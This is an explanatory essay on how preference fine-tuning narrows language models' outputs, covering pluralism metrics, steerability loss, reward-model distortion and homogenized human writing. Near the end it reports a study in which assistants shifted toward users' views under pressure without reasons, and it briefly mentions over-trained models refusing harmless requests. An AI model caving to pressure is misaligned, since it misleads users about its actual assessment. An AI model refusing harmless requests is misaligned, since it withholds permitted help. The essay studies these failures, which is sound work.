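Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. To measure it, researchers can survey people, group their replies into a list of reasonable answers, and calculate a response's recall, which is the share of the list it includes. For yes-or-no questions, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a simpler method, in which a language model labels each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many on the list raises the scores of responses that present a false balance.

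Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a perspective when a user asks for it. Human raters or a judge model decide whether each response reflects the requested perspective, and the score is the share of responses that do. A good test includes requests for both sides of each question, because a model that always answers "yes" would appear steerable if it were only asked for "yes".

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population does. It is useful for simulating surveys, but it requires a target population and reproduces that population's harmful views too.

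Training can improve one form of pluralism while damaging another. A model that replaces its mix of "yes" and "no" answers with a balanced response moves towards Overton pluralism and away from distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, since long chat responses usually mention several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model for Overton pluralism.

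### The Jensen-Shannon distance on a survey question

The usual measure of distributional pluralism compares two sets of answer shares, P for people and Q for the model, with their average, M:

JS divergence = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap.

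Suppose a survey asks how much people trust their local council, and 60% answer "a lot", 20% "a little" and 20% "not at all". A tuned model gives these answers 96%, 2% and 2% of the time. The averages of the two sets of percentages are 78%, 11% and 11%. The KL divergence from these averages is 0.118 for the people and 0.189 for the model. The JS divergence is the mean of these two values, 0.154, and the JS distance is its square root, 0.39.

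| | A lot | A little | Not at all | JS distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Tuned model | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Model that favours "a little" | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Model that favours "not at all" | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The last three models have the same JS distance for different reasons. The tuned model is too repetitive, while the other two are as varied as the people (their collision ratio is 1) but favour the wrong answer. Reporting entropy with the distance helps distinguish these cases.

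The JS distance also ignores the order of the answers, although "a little" is closer to "a lot" than "not at all" is. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 40% of the probability by one step gives a distance of 0.4, and moving it by two steps gives 0.8. The paper's alignment score, in the last column, is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance.

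### Opinions before and after tuning

Santurkar and colleagues provided early evidence that feedback training can make a model's opinions less representative. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the answer probabilities of nine models with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the overall public than any model's were.

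OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, had lower alignment scores than the company's base model, davinci. It scored 0.66 with very conservative respondents and 0.72 with liberal ones, while davinci scored 0.77 with both. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, which lowers the score even when that answer is a group's most common choice. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

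Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of 22 groups. They tried three ways of describing each group and kept the best result for each question. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to those of the requested group, and the models still represented some groups better than others. The study used multiple-choice answers, which may not match what the same models would write in a conversation.

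Later comparisons also found that models matched the distribution of human answers less closely after post-training. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the answers of models and US respondents on an international set of opinion questions. After post-training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between Japanese and US respondents was 0.26, so even before post-training, both models were further from US respondents than Japanese respondents were.

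Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested three newer model families on seven datasets and reported the divergence, which is the square of the distance. On the same international questions, the averages were:

| Model | Pretrained | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

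Standard post-training increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about random draws. The pretrained models match people's proportions well when they give a valid answer, but they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the divergence excludes the rest.

The last column shows results for the study's remedy, supervised training on tasks whose answers naturally vary, such as survey responses and poems. Each training example lists several outputs for the same task, so the model learns to predict a range of answers. Models trained this way put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers and matched the human proportions about as well as the pretrained models, or better. They started from pretrained weights and are not finished chat assistants. On chat prompts, they often ignored requirements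 such as "in five words".

### Varied answers without distinct viewpoints

A population can give varied answers because its members hold different views or because each member answers inconsistently. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguish these causes by asking each simulated person the same question twice. They had models simulate 150 people and name the colour each person most associated with each of 199 words. If answers from two different simulated people differ no more than two answers from the same one, the population has no distinct viewpoints, however varied its answers are.

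Real participants scored 15.8 on this measure of conceptual diversity, and every model scored well below that. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without it. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the gap between models and people. Giving each simulated person an unrelated or scrambled text to read first raised the score more than giving them a demographic profile did.

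In another test, real people and people simulated by the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Pairs of real people agreed about half the time, and statistical clustering suggested that they often had different concepts in mind, especially of politicians. Pairs of simulated people agreed no more often, but their disagreements mostly did not form clusters. Counting disagreements alone would therefore have made the models look at least as diverse as people. Murthy and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

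### Learning a person's view from examples

Users do not always state their perspective, so a model may have to infer it from their earlier answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues call the ability to adapt to information in the prompt "in-context steerability". In a typical test, the model reads several of one person's survey answers and predicts the next one.

Standard post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, a task close to what chat models train on. The researchers tried three prompt formats for the post-trained models and kept the best, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

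The models had not simply become worse at using examples. On tests of general ability, where each question has a correct answer, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this. Their comparison also covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate the preference stage.

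### Training toward one side of a value

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the training themselves to test whether preferring one view makes a model worse at expressing the opposite one. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite poles of a cultural value. One question is what to do after disagreeing with a team leader, where defending one's own view represents equal standing and deferring to the leader represents hierarchy. The questions cover six values, including individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty.

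For each value, they trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which made twelve copies. They kept 1,536 questions out of training, including every question about work or family, and tested three things on them:

- **Default behaviour:** which answer the model chooses when the prompt names no perspective.
- **Steerability:** whether it chooses the matching answer when told to follow a pole. A question counts only if the model follows both poles.
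- **Recognition:** whether it can identify which answer expresses a given pole. Again, it has to succeed for both.

The results for Llama 3.1 after supervised training were stark:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognizes the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% |

The starting default is 50% because each value has one copy trained toward each pole. The results were almost the same for work and family questions, so the models had learned a general lean toward one pole, not just the answers to particular questions. Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse" and that in the second "steerability loss".

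The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. When they were instructed to argue against the trained pole, their average score fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested pole. Models that almost never selected the opposing answer could still argue for it on average. The multiple-choice figures therefore overstate what a user would lose in conversation, although both measures show a loss.

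Preference fine-tuning also caused both effects. In the results below, a higher β means a stronger tie to the reference model. Dierking and colleagues define β the other way round, so their values are converted. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every β. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A strong tie to the reference model therefore left the model able to follow the opposite view but did not prevent the default from collapsing.

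The results of RLHF on Llama were less consistent. By default, the model chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 90% at β = 0.02. Multiple-choice steerability fell faster at lower β, as with DPO. In free text, however, the final steering score was higher at β = 0.001 (5.4) than at β = 0.1 (4.3), so lowering β does not always make the model less steerable.

Disagreement in the training data did little to prevent collapse. When 25% of the questions carried the opposite preference label, the default at the lowest β collapsed about as far as with unanimous labels (93% versus 92%). With 45% opposite labels, the figure was 70%. The reward model trained on the 75/25 data scored the majority's pole higher on nearly every question.

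The one-sided training is artificial. Each copy learned a single value from fewer than 260 questions, repeated for three rounds, whereas developers combine many goals and kinds of data. The experiment shows that preference training can damage steerability, but it did not measure how much commercial models have lost.

### Failure to recognize a view, and a partial repair

A model that doesn't express a requested view may be unable to identify the answer that fits that view, or it may identify the answer and still not choose it. In most of the steering failures in these experiments, the model also failed to identify the matching answer. On a smaller group of questions, it identified the answer but didn't choose it.

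Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to recognize which answer matched which pole. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, but the models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. Free-text steering also recovered to slightly above its original level. A developer could therefore keep a chosen default while restoring much of the model's ability to follow other views.

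The repair was uneven across the twelve models. One kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

Other results weaken the case that models lose steerability because they lose recognition. Before any training, Llama followed both poles on 88% of questions but recognized both on only 76%, so it could often follow a view without passing the recognition test. In a repeat of the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability there, to 66%.

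### Stance-distribution matching

Restoring steerability helps people who state their perspective, but everyone else still gets the default. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer set how often each perspective should appear by default. Let s be the shares of the perspectives in the model's responses and q the target shares. The method adds a penalty to the usual RLHF objective:

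average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) − γ · KL(s ‖ q)

They prove that the optimal share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) · (target share)^a, where a = γ/(β + γ)

The method changes how often each view appears, but the responses within a view keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF. The best-written responses for a view therefore don't become less likely relative to the others.

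In the earlier example where raters split 60/40, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 gives the majority answer 98% of the time. With a 60/40 target, γ = 0.1 lowers that to 90%, and γ = 0.9 lowers it to 68%. If γ stays fixed, reducing β further cannot eliminate the minority answer. The majority's share never exceeds about 70% at γ = 0.9, but it approaches 99% at γ = 0.1, so a weak penalty guarantees the minority answer a share of only about 1%.

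A language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen value, then rates each response on a seven-point scale between the poles. The training compares the target with the pooled ratings from all relevant prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples. The trained model could therefore meet the target with zero within-prompt diversity, by always answering some questions from one side and the rest from the other.

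Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs. In each, they rewarded one pole of one value and set a target for another value. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, and the rewarded pole still became dominant, as intended. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

### Views that never reach the raters

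Preference training can learn only from the responses that raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examined whether those responses cover what people want. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday prompts with four responses each. Two represented opposite values, one was balanced and one came from Llama 3.3. The main contrasts were religious and traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

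People's choices varied widely within every country and centred on the balanced position, but 21 language models answering the same prompts in English leaned almost exclusively toward secular and self-expressive values. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of the people's scores. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi. The main analysis excluded cases where people chose the Llama response, which may have exaggerated the difference between people's preferences and the models' answers.

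Developers usually collect preference data by drawing a few responses independently from a model and asking people to pick the best. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional response, four draws will include at least one only 15% of the time. In the study, an average of 15% of sets also included a traditional response, and 30% included a security-minded one. When a set has no traditional response, someone who wants one has to choose among secular responses. The reward model then learns which of these the person dislikes least, and the data doesn't record that they wanted a traditional one.

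Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one to 53%.

One experiment tested how the way responses are sampled affects training. A language model picked the response closest to a chosen value in each set, and Llama models were then fine-tuned on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO. With independently drawn responses, the tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original model in only about half of comparisons, roughly what chance would give. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, that figure rose to about 70% to 90%. Independent responses from 21 different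 models were much less effective than the negatively correlated ones, because those models all leaned the same way.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how people's opinions differ on a single prompt.

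A model trained on data that includes minority views may still not express them. Every training question in Dierking and colleagues' study included both poles, yet the models collapsed onto one. A single reward score fitted to Community Alignment could also favour the majority. But its prompts with ten or more raters could supply the target shares for a method such as stance-distribution matching. Otherwise, developers have to choose those shares themselves.

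## Judging whether homogenization is an alignment failure

A model's outputs can become less varied while the model still does what its developers and users want. Anyone who calls homogenization an alignment failure has to name a standard the model should meet, show that the loss of variety breaches it, and show that the breach leaves someone worse off. A drop in a diversity score is evidence that variety has fallen, but it doesn't establish what the standard should be or who is worse off.

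The choice of standard matters because a model can meet one and fail another. A single answer that most users find helpful may satisfy a developer who wants the highest average benefit, but it may not satisfy one who wants to serve every group acceptably. Variety can be useful even when users agree, because, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty.

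### What one reward score leaves out

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons pooled from many people, without including who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled data ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

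One example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but may greatly harm poorer students.

The table illustrates this with three groups, giving the benefit, from 0 to 1, that each group gets from each of three answers to a question about paying for college. Suppose people choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores equal to ten times these benefits. Someone would then pick an answer worth 0.15 over one worth 0.05 about 73% of the time.

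| | Savings plans | Merit scholarships | Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with savings (45%) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Students with top grades (30%) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Low-income students (25%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Borda count | 54% | 50% | 46% |

The savings plan answer has the highest Borda count, although the Pell Grant answer brings three times as much benefit on average. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, a model at the RLHF optimum gives the savings plan answer about 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. Average benefit falls from 0.13 before tuning to 0.09 at β = 0.1 and 0.08 at β = 0.01.

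This is a failure by the standard of average benefit, and the low-income students are clearly worse off. The underlying problem is that the model settled on the wrong answer, not that it lacks variety. A model that always described the Pell Grant would be just as repetitive, but it would bring an average benefit of 0.25, more than any fixed mixture of the three answers. Variety helps here only by reducing the risk of always giving the wrong answer.

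Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the students with top grades always put merit scholarships first and savings plans last, below even the Pell Grant, merit scholarships would win with a Borda count of 56%.

Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the answer that benefits them more, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. But if personal differences in benefit are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the reward model generally ranks the answers correctly. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so underweighting strong preferences somewhat may be welcome.

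Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, hidden context accounted for 47% of the variation in scores when the training data mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone. A developer could use the method to find prompts where a single score hides disagreement.

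### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) measures the loss as "distortion", which is the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve divided by the trained model's average benefit, for the population where this ratio is largest. For the college example alone, the ratio is about 3 when the model always gives the savings answer.

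The bounds depend on how sharply people's choices follow their benefits. Gölz and colleagues write this sharpness as β, but here it is κ, since β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty. If each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

when there are many possible answers. The bound is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 5.0 at κ = 10, the value in the college example. The proof uses a similar population, in which a small minority cares greatly about one answer and a lukewarm majority slightly prefers all the others. Their numbers balance so that every answer wins half of its comparisons, and the data then give no sign of which one the minority needs.

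Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can exceed this bound but never the bound's square, which is 25 at κ = 10. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with κ if people mostly compare answers that the reference model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those answers well but may misrank the others, and the limit can restrict the tuned model to those others. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

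Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion matches the lower bound. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to choose an answer that beats every other one head to head, a mistake that Nash learning avoids when the KL limit doesn't bind. In the college example, however, savings plans beat both other answers head to head, so Nash learning would choose them too.

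Knowing something about each user can help more than changing the voting rule. If the assistant gave each group its favourite answer, the average benefit would be 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the best single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that adapts to groups named in advance, even when the groups overlap (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*). They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A ratio of 1.28 is a real loss but far from the theoretical extremes, which are possible but not typical.

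### Do people's own texts become more alike?

Unlike the theorems, which concern what users receive, a separate line of evidence concerns what people produce with a model's help. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had access to AI.

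Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%, with the largest gains among writers who scored low on a creativity test. But each story also became more similar to the average story in its condition, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 with five. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of similarity scores among the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while the group's stories become less varied.

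The experiment does not show that preference fine-tuning caused this effect, because any shared source of ideas might have it. The best evidence on whether fine-tuning is the cause comes from *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023). They hired 38 writers to produce 300 essays, 100 without a model, 100 with the base model GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

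| | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, by about 8% on the first measure. The text people wrote themselves did not change, so the convergence came mainly from the model's suggestions. But the comparison combines the effects of all of InstructGPT's extra training. The significance test for similarity also treats the essays' scores as independent, although scores for essays on the same topic are calculated from overlapping comparisons.

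Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured variety within each person's ideas separately from variety between people. They analysed 33 people, who each brainstormed with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". With ChatGPT, ideas were closer to the group's average (a distance of 0.24 versus 0.28, or d = 0.47 in standard deviations). Each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, and covered 27% more categories. The number of ideas that nobody else had did not differ significantly between the two tools. Nobody worked unaided, so the group's ideas may have differed more with the cards because the cards increased variety, not because ChatGPT reduced it.

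*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effects from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect, which was stronger in tasks that constrain what the ideas can be about. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect size of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more like its peers than about 63% of unassisted pieces are like theirs.

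The effect can also depend on which kind of variety one measures. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined more genres when AI did more of the creative work, averaging 4.07 genres in the group with the most AI input and 3.45 in the group without AI. But the stories also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

This evidence establishes some convergence, but harm is harder to show. Evaluators preferred the stories produced by the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but each evaluator read only six, too few to show whether readers would tire of the sameness. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports on a 2026 opinion paper arguing that homogenization could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. That would be a serious harm, but the experiments did not measure it.

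### Safety, reliability and longer answers

Preference fine-tuning is meant to remove bad answers, which justifies narrowing only where the lost answers were bad. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls narrowing desirable for safety because it confines the model to safe responses, but warns that it also removes obscure factual knowledge and diverse reasoning. Excessive safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In Olmo 3, variety fell among correct answers too, so removing errors cannot justify the whole loss.

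Reliability may also matter more than variety. Someone who asks about a drug dose wants the right answer every time. Hubinger and colleagues go further in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), suggesting that mode collapse "might even be a desirable property from a safety perspective". They are discussing a model used to predict what humans would say. Pretraining penalises such a model heavily for missing things humans say, so it spreads its probability widely and sometimes produces text that no human would. RLHF pushes in the opposite direction, towards text that humans would approve of.

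That argument supports removing strange outputs, but not reducing a hundred sensible answers to one. Predictability and repetition are also separable. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models predict their own text better than base models do, even after accounting for its lower diversity. A model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence match its accuracy less closely on questions. A user who sees the same answer ten times may mistake the repetition for certainty that the model should not have.

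A different defence is that one long answer can replace several short ones. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. On 434 contested questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long and much more similar to one another, but they usually presented both sides, while the base model's answers usually took one. When a base answer contained information missing from the chat answer, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity occurs because the chat model filters out unhelpful content and merges information from several answers into one.

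This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the variety between answers, but it has limits. The chat model was an early one, and GPT-4, itself preference-tuned, may give too little weight to unusual information. Some tuned models also write much shorter answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and overlapped even more with one another in wording. Most importantly, merging works for facts and arguments but not for stories, because combining five plots into one story does not give a reader five stories.

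### Can users steer away from the default?

A narrow default may do little harm if users can get another answer by asking. Dierking and colleagues accept such a default as a fallback, provided the model adapts once it learns more about the user. For example, a recipe assistant should adapt when a user turns out to be vegan. But in their experiments, one-sided training also weakened the ability to adapt, so developers need to test steerability.

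Steering also requires users to notice that something is missing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people kept their own lists varied because they could see when ideas repeated, but could not see what other ChatGPT users were getting. Even a perfectly steerable model would not help a writer who believes a common idea is original. A provider could help by warning users when many others have received something similar.

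### Agreement with each user as the real failure

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that chat assistants fail by agreeing with whoever is talking to them, rather than by covering too few views. If a town were split evenly over a ban on cars and an assistant agreed with each resident, its answers across the town would match public opinion perfectly, but no resident would hear an opposing argument from it.

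To test for this, they wrote 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, finance and work. In each one, the user first asks for guidance while stating a view, then insists on a stronger version of it without offering new evidence. Three independent annotators coded Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to all the prompts and GPT-4o's replies to 100 of them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
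| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position that rested on reasons | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |
| Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The score in the last row ranges from 0 to 1. A reply scores above 0 only if it marks its view as partial, names the opposing view or evidence, and either justifies keeping its position or changes it at least partly for a reason.

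The figures show a serious weakness, but they probably overstate it. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards them was not always a mistake. The annotators also had to code unclear cases as giving in, which raises the measured rate, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues describe that rate as a lower bound. The study also made no comparison with earlier checkpoints, so it cannot show how much of the behaviour came from preference fine-tuning.

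The finding also does not rule out a lack of coverage. A model can favour one view when the user states none and then abandon it when the user objects. The usual tests with neutral prompts would detect only the first fault.

But the two diagnoses can lead to opposite remedies. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite answers. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average benefit of one half, while giving each type its preferred answer raises it to 1. This serves users well when the question is about college funding, but on a political question it might be exactly the agreement that Vishwarupe and colleagues object to, so choosing a standard has to come before choosing a remedy.

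### Four requests

The same fall in diversity can therefore be a success for one request and a failure for another.

| Request | Would one repeated answer be a failure? | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | Only if it is wrong | Accuracy |
| Should our town ban cars from its centre? | Yes if it takes one side, but not if it presents the main views fairly | Views covered in each answer, steerability to both sides and behaviour under pressure |
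| Write a short story | Not for one reader, but perhaps for a whole readership | Distinct plots across separate sessions, compared with the same number of human writers |
| Draw a portrait of "a doctor" | Yes, if every portrait shows the same kind of person | Apparent attributes across many seeds, compared with a stated target |

For the arithmetic question, entropy would fall by the same amount whether training made the model settle on 408 or on a wrong answer, so judging whether the drop is a failure requires measuring accuracy. If a teacher instead asked for several ways to do the multiplication, the number of correct methods would matter.

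A one-sided answer about the car ban fails the residents whose arguments it leaves out. The model should present both sides by default, but it also has to argue either side on request, such as when a resident wants help with a speech against the ban. If a user merely mentions an opinion, the model should still include the other side. Testing this last behavior requires a conversation of more than one turn.

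The story is the hardest case to judge. A user who wants one good story may be better off with a tuned model, but different users receive more similar stories, and longer responses cannot make up for that loss of variety. Whether the loss breaches a standard depends on how much responsibility a developer has for literature as a whole and on how varied human writers' stories would be with the same prompt. Without such stories for comparison, the evidence supports a loss of collective variety but does not yet establish an alignment failure.

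When a model draws doctors, each portrait may be faultless and the set still unacceptable. Raters who compare one image with another cannot see this fault, so ordinary preference data doesn't train the model to correct it. Whether this is an alignment failure also depends on the target. Suppose that 60% of a country's doctors are men. A model that draws men 60% of the time matches the profession but misses an even split, and a developer could defend either target. A model that draws men 95% of the time misses both. If the reference model already did so, the finished model still fails, but preference fine-tuning did not cause the failure.
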